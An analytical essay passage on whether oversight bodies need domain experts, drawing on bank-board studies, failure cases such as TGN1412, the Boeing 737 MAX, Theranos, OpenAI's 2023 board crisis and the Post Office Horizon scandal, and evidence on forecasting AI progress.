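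A lack of variety does not fully explain the effect. Almandoz and Tilcsik compare a board of five bankers, three lawyers and two doctors with one of two bankers, five lawyers and three doctors. Two directors picked at random from either board have different professions 69 per cent of the time, but the first board has more directors who share the training that the bank's decisions depend on.

The interviews make the explanations believable, but they don't show that bankers caused the failures. Owners who want to grow fast by making risky loans may recruit bankers to help them. A bank already in difficulty may also ask experienced people for help. In both cases, bankers would be on the board when the bank failed without having made failure more likely.

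### Can both findings be right?

The German study seems to support having more experts on boards and the American one fewer. This may be because the American boards already had more experts. Most of them had at least two bankers among an average of ten directors, so the study provides little evidence about boards with none. The worst German boards seem to have had few or no members who understood the products. Adding a first or second expert could help a board a great deal, even if adding a sixth would harm it.

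A calculation shows how this could happen without any overconfidence. Suppose a board of eleven votes on an unfamiliar kind of loan. Bankers misjudge it 30 per cent of the time, and when one does, they all do, because they learned the same rules. Each lay director misjudges it 40 per cent of the time, independently of everyone else. Boards with different numbers of bankers then reach the wrong decision this often:

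| Bankers | Lay directors | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 25% |
| 2 | 9 | 22% |
| 6 | 5 | 30% |

The board with two bankers does best, even though a banker is a better judge than any of the lay directors. On the board with six bankers, the bankers always outvote the other directors, so the board is wrong as often as a single banker, 30 per cent of the time. The board with two bankers is also wrong 30 per cent of the time if its nine lay directors copy the bankers. Its advantage shrinks if the lay directors tend to make the same mistakes as one another.

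The studies may also have compared experts with different kinds of lay director. A politician on the board of a state-owned bank usually knows little about banking, and may also want the bank to support local employers or pay for popular projects. A dentist on the board of a community bank probably has no such aim. Hau and colleagues cite three studies as showing that political influence often accompanies less competent boards and worse results. If political influence caused the worse results, those banks needed more independent directors, whether lay or expert.

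The evidence on politicians is limited. At 30 Spanish banks, political influence was associated with worse changes in credit ratings, but its effect on lending was unclear. At 20 Chinese banks, it was associated with lower efficiency but had no clear effect on returns. Political influence probably explains some of the poor results at public banks, but not all of them.

The studies are harder to reconcile by supposing that experts help in calm conditions and hurt in uncertain ones, because the higher-scoring German boards came through the financial crisis better, and that was one of the most uncertain periods in banking. Hau and Thum's explanation is that weak boards had let managers take big risks in earlier years, which the crisis exposed. If so, the decisions that mattered were made in calmer times. Almandoz and Tilcsik, by contrast, studied uncertainty in a bank's own business, such as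 lending to a new kind of customer, which a board has to deal with as it arises.

Duchin and colleagues found that outsiders do worst at companies whose profits analysts can't predict, which appears to conflict with the finding that non-bankers seem to be most useful at banks where nobody can be sure what will happen. The explanation may be that earnings are hard to predict for two reasons. Sometimes insiders know the answer and others don't, which puts an outsider at a disadvantage. When nobody knows, an insider's confidence has little basis and a sceptical outsider loses nothing by asking questions. Analysts will disagree in both situations, although Duchin and colleagues meant to measure only the insiders' advantage.

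Of these explanations, the number of experts fits the findings best. It depends on experts making some of the same mistakes, which is likely among people with the same training, and it allows both studies to be right. Researchers could test it by estimating the effect of each additional banker separately and checking whether it turns from good to bad. They would still need to account for the fact that banks choose their directors.

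### How many bankers sit on bank boards?

Few listed banks risk having too many experts among their outside directors. In *Boards of Banks*, Ferreira, Kirchmaier and colleagues (2025) collected the careers of 32,054 directors at 1,589 listed banks worldwide between 2000 and 2020. They counted an outside director as having banking experience if that person had ever been a manager or top executive at any bank. The median share of outside directors with such experience was 14 per cent.

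In 2020 the share was 17 per cent at American banks and 24 per cent elsewhere. It had risen over time but was still low, given that a lack of expertise had become a standard explanation for the 2007 crisis. These figures exclude the executives on the board, who are presumably bankers, so a typical board hears plenty of expert opinion, but mostly from the people it is supposed to oversee.

A bank's country explains most of the variation in how independent its board is, but very little of the variation in its directors' experience. Ferreira and colleagues think this is because laws require independence much more strictly than knowledge. Experienced directors also tend to hold more board seats, especially at banks, which suggests that there are too few of them.

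Since 2009, German law has required the members of a bank's supervisory board, taken together, to have the knowledge, skills and experience to do the job, and the financial regulator can check that they do. Hau and colleagues scored the boards again in 2023, when 17 of the original banks were left. Most scores had risen only slightly, and some of the rise may reflect the growing number of people with degrees. Public banks were still well behind. The regulator had rejected very few candidates since 2010. A vague standard is easy to meet, and a regulator needs strong evidence to reject an accomplished candidate for not knowing enough.

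Requiring independent directors may even have done harm. Ferreira and colleagues cite a study in which financial firms with more independent boards lost more in the crisis, and another in which American banks with more independent directors were more likely to receive government bailouts. They also cite Minton, Taillard and Williamson, who linked several characteristics of financial firms' boards to performance in the crisis. Independent directors who didn't understand the business may have failed to stop bad decisions. But boards tended to become more independent as banks grew in the years before 2008, so some of these results may reflect the banks' size rather than their boards' independence.

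### Profit and safety

Nearly all of these studies measure what a board did for the company or its owners. Assessing whether a board kept other people safe requires a different measure, because a decision can increase a company's profits while harming other people.

Suppose a chemical company could spend $10 million a year to cut the annual chance of a serious accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. An accident would do $5 billion of damage, but the company would have to pay only $500 million of it before going bankrupt. The spending would prevent an average of $50 million of damage a year, which is 1 per cent of $5 billion, but it would save the company only $5 million. A board that approved it would therefore make the company less profitable and would be rated poorly in a study that judged boards by returns.

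The harm may also come too late for a study to record. Duchin and colleagues followed their companies for five years, and a company with a 1 per cent risk of disaster each year has a 95 per cent chance of getting through five years without one. During that time, a board that saves money on safety will usually look better than one that doesn't. Share prices would reflect the risk only if investors knew about it and expected the company to pay for the damage.

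Some measures of profit can rise because a company is taking more risk. The Portuguese banks with better-educated boards had lower returns on assets but higher returns on equity (the owners' money). Borrowing can produce this pattern. A bank that earns 1 per cent on assets worth ten times its equity returns 10 per cent to its owners. If it borrows until its assets are fifteen times its equity and then earns only 0.9 per cent on them, the owners get 13.5 per cent. But a 7 per cent fall in the value of its assets, which the bank would have survived before, would now wipe it out.

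The financial crisis provided some evidence that serving a bank's owners can conflict with limiting risk. Ferreira and colleagues cite work by Beltratti and Stulz showing that banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse during the crisis. Other research has found that banks run more in shareholders' interests take more risks, so a board can do what the owners want and still leave the public worse off.

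Survival is a better indicator of safety than profit is, since a failed bank can hurt its depositors and the banks it owes money to. But a reckless bank may survive because a government rescues it, and a careful one may close because a larger competitor opened nearby. The link between survival and safety is even weaker in other industries. A drug company, for example, can survive for decades after selling a harmful product.

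Even a perfectly randomized experiment could mislead if it measured outcomes badly. Atanasov and Black imagine assigning audit committees to companies at random to see whether the committees prevent fraud. If the researchers define fraud badly or miss most of it, they may find no effect when there is one. Measures of safety would have similar faults, because a company whose board encourages staff to report accidents will seem to have more of them.

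Researchers could still use a closer measure of safety than profits. Regulators record plane incidents, product recalls and workplace injuries, which are common enough in some industries to compare companies over a few years. A study could check whether the numbers changed after a company appointed its first director with experience in the field, and whether a second or third made any further difference. Minor incidents may have different causes from disasters, but counting them would at least measure harm to people.

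## Case reports of oversight that failed

Unlike company accounts and share prices, court files, official inquiries and sworn testimony sometimes reveal what directors knew when they made a bad decision. Asking the same questions about each failure makes the cases easier to compare: what did the overseers know, could they have understood it, and were they free to act?

The answers separate four things that overseers can lack. They lack information when important facts never reach them, and expertise when they have the facts but can't interpret them. They lack independence when they have a personal reason not to object, and power when their objections make no lasting difference. The remedies differ, so another engineer on a board won't help much if nobody sends the board engineering reports, and better reports won't help directors whom the chief executive can replace at will.

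### TGN1412

On 13 March 2006, six healthy volunteers at a private research unit in Northwick Park Hospital, London, became the first people to receive TGN1412, an antibody designed to act on the immune system. All six suffered multiple organ failure, according to *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*. They all survived, but some had long-term consequences, according to the Royal Statistical Society (2007).

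The trial had needed two approvals. The medicines regulator assessed the drug and the animal data, while an ethics committee considered the trial's design, the risks to volunteers and the consent process. The animal data looked reassuring because macaques had tolerated about 500 times the volunteers' dose.

The health secretary appointed an Expert Scientific Group under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, to learn from the disaster. Science Business's *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial* reports that the group concluded the laboratory and animal studies had met the regulations but had not predicted a safe dose. The overseers therefore had the information the rules required, and it misled them. A team of 20 at a national laboratory needed six months to reproduce the reaction in human cells.

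One theory was that the reaction depended on a type of immune cell that the animals lacked or had only in an undeveloped form. *How Can Institutional Review Boards Best Interpret Preclinical Data?* points out that nobody could have learned this from the animal results. A reviewer would have had to ask whether the animals' immune systems were enough like a human's. A lay member can ask that about any drug, but only a specialist would have seen why the question mattered so much for this one. Even a specialist might not have known the answer in 2006.

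The dosing schedule was much easier to question. Staff dosed the volunteers about ten minutes apart, and symptoms took roughly an hour to appear, so nearly everyone had received the drug before anybody fell ill. Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials* reports that the group recommended giving the first dose in similar trials to one person, then waiting long enough for a reaction to develop before dosing anyone else. That would have spared five of the six, and a person could suggest it without knowing any immunology. The medical members of the ethics committee evidently hadn't insisted on it either.

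Waiting also costs little compared with the harm it could prevent. Suppose a delay costs £10,000 and a severe reaction in five more volunteers would do harm valued at £10 million. The committee should then require the delay even if it thinks such a reaction very unlikely, as long as it puts the probability above 10,000/10,010,000, or about 0.1 per cent.

The group made 22 recommendations, several of which would give overseers more expertise. Applied Clinical Trials lists one that calls for advice from independent experts before anyone approves a trial of a high-risk substance. Others called for more open information, such as an open database of adverse results, because a committee can't learn from unpublished trials.

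Nothing suggests that anyone prevented the ethics committee from refusing the trial. The investigation was less clearly independent at first, because the regulator was examining a trial it had approved. *Further lessons from the TGN1412 tragedy* reports that the BMJ and other journals called for a separate inquiry. Duff's group produced one, but a critic quoted in Chemistry World's *Experts release interim report on UK clinical trials* complained that it had studied the science and not the conduct of the trial.

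### Boeing and the 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. The model's larger engines tended to tilt its nose up, so Boeing had added software called MCAS to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one external sensor, and in both crashes it pushed the nose down when it shouldn't have.

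Boeing's shareholders sued its directors for failing to oversee safety, and a Delaware judge let the main claim go ahead (*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Zurn, 2021). At that stage the judge had to rely on the shareholders' complaint and the documents behind it, and the case settled before a trial could test them.

According to that account, the directors knew very little. None of the board's five standing committees was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk in general but never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX between its development and its grounding in 2019. Employees' safety concerns went to an internal review body run by middle managers, which had no link to the board. In summer 2018 a senior engineer at the factory wrote to managers that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing plane, but no such complaint reached the directors.

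When Boeing's board approved the 737 MAX in August 2011, directors asked about engine options, the schedule and penalties in customers' contracts. According to three people who were there, none asked how larger engines would affect safety.

Boeing's lay directors could have understood the central flaw, that the software relied on a single sensor, if someone had described it. But they would first have needed to know that the software existed. A bird or ice can disable this type of sensor, and airlines and others sent US regulators more than 216 reports of failures between 2004 and 2019. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether a single failed sensor could cause trouble.

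Boeing's analysts found that a failure could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, then assumed that pilots would respond within four. A lay director might have asked where the four seconds came from, but an experienced pilot would have been better able to say that the figure was far too low.

The directors may also have lacked information partly because they lacked expertise. The complaint describes many of them as political insiders or executives with financial backgrounds. An aerospace engineer among them would have known that moving an engine changes how a plane flies, and might have asked what Boeing was doing about it. The board did have technical knowledge, but it came from Dennis Muilenburg, an engineer who was chief executive from 2015 and chairman from 2016, and whom the directors were supposed to oversee.

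Muilenburg did not write to the board until a week after the first crash. He told it that the company believed the fleet was safe, but did not mention MCAS. The Wall Street Journal then reported that airlines and pilots had not known about the software. A director forwarded a summary to Muilenburg, who told the board that the article was "categorically false". The directors had two conflicting accounts, one from an executive with an obvious interest in the answer. They had the authority to hire an outside engineer to find out who was right.

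US regulators had estimated that, without a fix, the planes then in service would have a fatal crash every two to three years on average. That implies a chance of roughly 10 to 15 per cent in the four months before the second crash. People without an engineering degree can judge such a risk unacceptable.

The settlement was for $237.5 million, JD Supra reports. It also required Boeing to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety within a year, and to create an ombudsperson role so that staff doing certification work could raise concerns. The bank studies give some reason to expect that a board's first expert will help it, but at Boeing that expert would also have needed the information an ombudsperson could provide.

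In *Boeing*, Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) describe the ruling as one of several under which independent directors may be personally liable for failing to oversee a company's core risks. This gives directors a strong reason to set up a reporting system, but less reason to make sure they understand the reports.

### Theranos

Theranos, a California company, claimed it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. By 2014 investors valued it at about $9 billion. Its directors included former US secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, a former defense secretary, and several retired senators and military officers. The few doctors who served on the board were not specialists in laboratory testing.

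In October 2015 John Carreyrou reported in The Wall Street Journal that Theranos ran most of its blood tests on machines from other manufacturers. Theranos later withdrew two years of results from its own device. In 2022 a jury convicted its founder and chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors. James Mattis, a retired general and former Theranos director, testified that he had not known how much the company relied on other firms' machines.

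A laboratory scientist on the board would probably have asked early for data comparing the device with standard equipment, but lay directors could also have demanded a test and understood the result. For example, an outside laboratory could have checked the device on samples from 100 patients, with the board agreeing beforehand to reject it if five or more results were wrong. A device that errs 1 per cent of the time would fail this test less than once in 200 attempts, while one that errs 10 per cent of the time would pass about 2 per cent of the time. The board never obtained an independent test of this kind, for which it would still have needed an expert to decide how large a difference counts as an error.

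One director, Shultz, heard from his grandson Tyler, who worked at the company, that its results were unreliable, but Shultz believed Holmes. His loyalty to her seems to have mattered more than his ignorance of blood tests, since most people would take such a warning from a relative seriously.

The directors also had little power, because Holmes held more than 99 per cent of the votes and could have replaced anyone who opposed her. The directors could still have resigned publicly, which might have badly damaged a company that relied on their reputations.

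### OpenAI in November 2023

In 2023 the board of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The board's members were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy. Sutskever was a leading AI researcher, so the board had technical ability.

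On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside members removed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's biggest investor. Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner and McCauley lost their seats when he returned, according to CBS News.

Former directors and executives described these events under oath in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), covering the trial for The Verge, report Toner's testimony that she learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, which didn't surprise her because she was used to the board not being very well informed. She said that Altman's removal began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns, and that the reason for it was a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and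 candour. Sutskever had been thinking about those concerns for around a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, supported part of this account. She described Altman telling one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

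Altman rejected the accusation. He testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also criticised how the board had handled his removal. The company had already commissioned a law firm's review, which concluded in 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. It also found that worries about product safety had not prompted the decision.

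KTVU's *Live updates* reports that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims were mainly about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the 2026 verdict doesn't settle who was right.

If Toner's account is accurate, more technical knowledge would have helped her little. A director can't assess a product before its release if nobody tells her about it, and deciding whether an executive is honest takes documents and witnesses. Sutskever was useful to the outside directors mostly because he worked at the company and saw Altman often. That also made it hard for him to resist his colleagues, and within days he signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return.

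The board had as much legal power as a board can have, but the staff and Microsoft could undo its decision by leaving with the company's most valuable knowledge. The directors told staff very little about their reasons, and might have kept more support if they had explained them in detail.

### Which lack mattered most?

| Case | Information | Expertise | Independence | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
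| TGN1412 | Met the rules but misled | Too little immunology | No known problem | Sufficient |
| Boeing | Very little on safety | Mostly within management | Chief executive also chaired the board | Sufficient |
| Theranos | Controlled by the founder | Too little on laboratory tests | Some loyalty to the founder | Very weak |
| OpenAI | Poor, according to Toner | Sufficient | One key member was an employee | Strong in law, weak in practice |

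The TGN1412 trial most clearly supports including domain experts, because the overseers could have read the whole file and still missed the biological danger. At Boeing, a plain description of MCAS would probably have helped more than another qualified expert on the board. At Theranos and OpenAI, even a well-informed majority of experts on the board might have lost a fight with the chief executive.

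The categories overlap, however. People who don't understand a subject may not know which documents to request, so a lack of expertise can cause what looks like a lack of information. A lack of information can also cause a lack of expertise, because directors who never see technical reports cannot learn from them. An organisation can exploit its overseers' lack of expertise by sending them so much material that only an expert could find the important page.

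### What failures leave out

People remember these cases because they ended badly, which limits what anyone can infer from them. Suppose ten of an industry's 1,000 companies have disasters, and nine of those ten have no engineer among their outside directors. If 900 of the 1,000 companies have no such director, the disaster rate is 1 per cent with or without one. If only 500 have none, the rate is 1.8 per cent without an engineer and 0.2 per cent with one. The ten disasters are the same in both scenarios, so they alone can't show whether engineers help.

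Successful oversight is also much harder to notice than failed oversight. If an ethics committee had insisted that one volunteer receive TGN1412 before the others, the trial would have injured one person and few people would remember it.

Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. An engineer's worried message stands out when a lawyer quotes it in a complaint, but staff at a large manufacturer raise many concerns, and most are not followed by a crash. The witnesses also have interests, since Boeing's shareholders wanted compensation and Toner and Altman both have reputations to defend.

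OpenAI's board shows that having a leading expert among the directors doesn't guarantee effective oversight, but one case can't show whether boards with such experts usually do better.

### A question from a jury

The British Post Office scandal includes a rare documented example of a good lay question. The Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches when their accounts didn't match the figures in Horizon, the accounting software Fujitsu supplied. Suzanne Palmer went on trial for false accounting in 2007.

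At a hearing of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2023), a lawyer described Palmer's memory of her trial. On the third morning, the jury asked what Palmer was supposed to do if she didn't agree with Horizon's figure. Neither the prosecutor nor anyone from the Post Office had an answer. The jury acquitted her on all three counts, after 35 minutes according to the case closure report.

The evidence that the question was asked is Palmer's memory. Lisa Allen, who had investigated Palmer for the Post Office, didn't recall the question or much else about the trial. Allen also said the case concerned scratchcards and error notices, not an ordinary cash shortfall.

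The jurors' question exposed a fault in how the Post Office used Horizon, rather than a bug in the software. The organisation held people responsible for figures they had no effective way to dispute, and the jurors didn't need to know how the software worked to ask about that. Allen told the inquiry that she and her colleagues never challenged Fujitsu's statements that the system was robust, because they believed the statements came from an expert and she had no understanding of how it worked. But checking Palmer's story took no technical skill. The helpline's log had 57 entries for her branch, many about technical faults in August 2005, the month she had mentioned in her interview.

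Other juries convicted defendants. Personnel Today reports that more than 900 people were prosecuted on the basis of the faulty Horizon software between 2000 and 2015, and that a jury found Seema Misra guilty of theft in 2010. Saunders Law argues that only the defendant would have told jurors that Horizon was unreliable, because prosecutors never acknowledged its bugs. Misra did have an expert witness, who evidently couldn't persuade the jury. The convictions stood until 2021, when the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 it considered in *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd*, as Cornerstone Barristers' *Paul Marshall in conversation about the Post Office Scandal* (2025) recounts.

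Palmer's jury could acquit her, but it had no power to make the Post Office answer its question or investigate Horizon. Allen couldn't recall any review after the acquittal. Palmer's lawyer told the inquiry that the Post Office never reinstated her and that she was bankrupt until 2016.

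## Which oversight judgments need domain expertise

Whether oversight needs experts depends on the judgment being made, and most oversight bodies make several kinds in a single meeting. The overseers of the TGN1412 trial needed to know immunology to see why macaques might be a poor guide to humans, but the jurors who acquitted Suzanne Palmer could ask what she could have done about a wrong figure without knowing about software.

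### Three tests for placing a judgment

The first step is to ask whether a judgment depends on facts or on values. If two members could agree on every fact, including the odds of harm, and still reasonably disagree, as the two members weighing up the insulin pump did, the judgment is at least partly about values, and a technical career gives nobody special authority over it. If agreeing on the facts would end the argument, the judgment is factual.

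Many factual questions don't need an expert, because a non-expert can check the answer against results or records. In Goldman's example, a car owner checks the mechanic's work by driving the car. A director can compare dates to find out whether a safety review took place before a launch. But results help only if they arrive in time, and waiting for an accident is not an acceptable way to find out whether a reactor is safe. Checking records also depends on the organisation keeping them and handing them over.

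When a non-expert can't check a factual question, the next step is to find out whether there is an opposing expert who can see the same data as the first and has no reason to go along with them. Going by the jury experiments and the debates between AI systems, lay people gain most when the dispute comes down to something anyone can see, such as a quotation from a document, and much less when it takes technical skill to follow.

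Overseers need a domain expert among them or working for them when nobody outside the field can check the answer to a factual question and no opposing expert is available. That expert should also be independent, or the overseers will still be relying on the people they oversee.

### Ten common judgments

These tests, together with the evidence from juries, committees, panels and boards, sort ten common judgments like this:

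| Judgment | What it requires | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a test measure what it claims? | Domain expertise and skill in designing tests | Mock jurors missed most design flaws; expert reviewers found recurring flaws in AI tests | Fairly strong |
| Does a statistical inference hold? | Statistical training, from any field | Mock juries made errors about DNA odds that discussion didn't correct | Fairly strong |
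| What will a system be able to do next? | Close knowledge of the field, or forecasting skill and frequent updating | Forecasts of AI progress since 2022 | Moderate |
| Is a hazard missing from the list? | Domain expertise for technical hazards, varied experience for social ones | The TGN1412 trial; concerns that citizen panels added | Weak, a few cases |
| Do two experts really disagree? | Enough knowledge to find the exact point in dispute | Jurors' confusion over heteroplasmy; surveys of forecasters | Weak to moderate |
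| Is an explanation clear to those affected? | Resemblance to those affected | Recordings in which lay members concentrated on consent forms | Moderate on what they discuss, weak on whether forms improve |
| Is a risk acceptable, and who bears it? | Values, applied to experts' estimates | The decision threshold; the English juries' votes on AI | Strong as logic, but no right answer to test against |
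| Does a conflict of interest exist? | Financial and employment records | Company-funded drug reports were rarely unfavourable | Strong that conflicts matter, weak that lay members find them |
| Did management take a promised step? | Dated records, plus an expert if quality matters | Cases such as the Post Office, where a helpline log supported a defendant's account | Weak, a few cases |
| Is management evasive? | Independence and persistence, sometimes with technical help | The failures at Boeing, Theranos and OpenAI | Weak, and partly in dispute |

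Lay people notice some flawed studies. In *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010), 223 people eligible for jury service read about a trial in which an expert described his own study of witnesses' memory. Depending on the version they read, the study was valid, lacked a control group, had a confound (another difference between the groups that could explain the result), or might have been biased by the experimenter. Readers rated the evidence significantly lower only when the control group was missing.

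Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence?* describes the same pattern. It adds that mock jurors were less critical of scientific evidence in a trial than elsewhere, perhaps because they assumed the court had already checked it. Directors may likewise assume that a test result in their official papers has already been checked.

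Domain experts can also design flawed tests. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI language models. The benchmarks came from leading conferences and were presumably designed by domain experts, yet the reviewers found recurring problems with the tasks, the scoring and what the tests were supposed to measure. Finding such flaws seems to take someone who knows how tests go wrong and has no stake in the test succeeding. A lay member can still ask what problems a system could have after passing a test. For example, if a chatbot refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests in plain English, they can ask how often it refuses when someone disguises the request.

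Statistical training applies across fields. A statistician who has spent a career on crop yields could notice that a trial of heart surgery had too few patients. A committee can therefore fill a lay seat with a statistician from another field, although that person may be no more like a typical patient than the surgeons are.

Nobody can tell from reading a list of hazards what it leaves out, but experts and lay members can estimate how many they have missed by writing separate lists and comparing them. Suppose the experts name 20 hazards, the lay members name 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The lay members have found half of the experts' hazards. If their 15 are also half of all the hazards, the total is 30. The two lists contain 25 different hazards, so about five are missing. The number missing is probably higher, because some hazards are obvious to both groups and others to neither.

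The clarity of a patient leaflet is easier to check, and checking it does not require a committee member, lay or expert. If 30 per cent of patients would misunderstand the leaflet, asking eight patients to explain it back will reveal the problem 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7^8).

Two experts who seem to disagree may be using a word differently, weighing harms differently or expecting different things to happen. A chair with no technical training can start to tell these apart by asking both for the probability of the same precisely worded event. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues did this with 77 people, 47 of them specialists in biosecurity or virology. The event was a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The middle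 half of the answers ran from 0.005 per cent to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range, so these people disagreed about how likely the outbreak was.

The range of the forecasters' estimates narrowed after they learned the result of a relevant experiment and saw one another's forecasts. But Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes an earlier project in which experts and skilled forecasters discussed global risks and competed for prizes, and still did not converge. New evidence may narrow a disagreement more than discussion does, though people may also move towards the middle simply because they have seen others' forecasts.

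Even professionals need to be careful with the wording. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran both projects, had to revise its launch post *Introducing LEAP* because it misinterpreted one survey question. The question asked for a prediction of what the panel would later agree on, not the probability that something would happen.

Lay members can more easily judge conflicts of interest and broken promises, because they can read contracts and compare dates. However, a register of interests may show that a reviewer owns shares in the company, but only someone in the field knows that the reviewer's laboratory depends on the company's grants. A dated report can prove that an outside team tested a product before launch, but not that the team tried hard to break it.

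An executive who won't give a figure may be evasive or honestly uncertain. A member can ask what the executive would need to find out, who will do it and by when. An honest expert can usually answer, which gives the board a commitment to check later. Asking this won't expose a confident falsehood, such as the flat denial that Boeing's directors allegedly received after the first crash.

### Forecasting what AI will do next

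Researchers can score forecasts against what has happened by a set date, which they can't do for most oversight judgments. The Forecasting Research Institute compares domain experts with superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting events, mostly in geopolitics. Most superforecasters are presumably lay people when it comes to AI, but they are skilled at forecasting. Comparing them with both experts and the public helps to separate knowledge of a field from skill at forecasting.

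The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. Researchers now know the outcome of 38 of its 172 questions. Four of these concerned AI's scores on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading (QuALITY), and when it would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The groups had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

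| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold standard in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts were closer, but both groups had expected slower progress. All four outcomes happened largely because language models improved faster than most people expected, so they are weaker evidence for the experts than four unrelated successes would be.

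The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by more. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but this made their forecasts more accurate only on AI. Part of the AI experts' advantage may therefore have come from enthusiasm for their field.

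Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate. Educated members of the public did much worse, at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. Individual forecasters failed to beat a method that simply extended the current trend, so a lay board could have matched most participants by using that method. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than one person's forecasts, though it didn't clearly beat the trend either. Many of the questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events, which suit trend extension, but the method works less well when progress speeds up.

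AI progress sped up. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a writer on AI who took part in one of the institute's panels, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 94 per cent by September. Todd blames this partly on uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the recent faster trend would last. Anyone simply extending a trend line would have had the same trouble deciding which one to extend.

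Experts have made very large forecasting errors. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

In Todd's tally, the leaders of AI companies were usually only a little too optimistic. Like the insiders in Harris and Raviv's model, they know things that outsiders don't, including how well their unreleased systems work. They also benefit when investors believe that progress is fast. A board could reasonably use their forecasts of what the next system will do and still rely on someone else to estimate the danger. The tally is one person's selection of measures, though, and several of them reflect the same burst of progress.

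People who follow AI closely can make accurate forecasts over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 volunteers, 73 per cent of whom reported some experience in AI. Their median forecast for the score on the FrontierMath test at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. They did less well on consequences, which usually matter more to an overseer than a test score. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and similar weapons to "high", which it did.

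Superforecasters have since caught up with the experts. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2037. Since the previous summer, superforecasters had also raised their estimate of AI's importance more than experts had, while the public's had hardly changed. Most people evidently don't keep up with the evidence, but a lay member who does may not stay behind the experts for long.

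Knowing a field can even be a handicap when a question also depends on something outside it. Parry and colleagues asked superforecasters and virologists to predict the results of an experiment that gave 153 beginners laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. One group of beginners could use the internet, and another could also use AI models. Only 6.6 per cent of the internet group and 5.2 per cent of the AI group finished the three main tasks. Superforecasters had predicted 8 and 16 per cent, and virologists 30 and 40. Virologists may forget how hard these tasks are for a beginner. Only 17 virologists took part, though, and the differences between groups weren't statistically significant.

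Specialists overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory, but an earlier survey found that they underestimated how well it would do on a written test about laboratory work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most of the biologists, biosecurity specialists and superforecasters surveyed expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test only after 2030. An OpenAI model had already done so by April 2025. A board that saw only the test score might also overestimate how much AI would help beginners.

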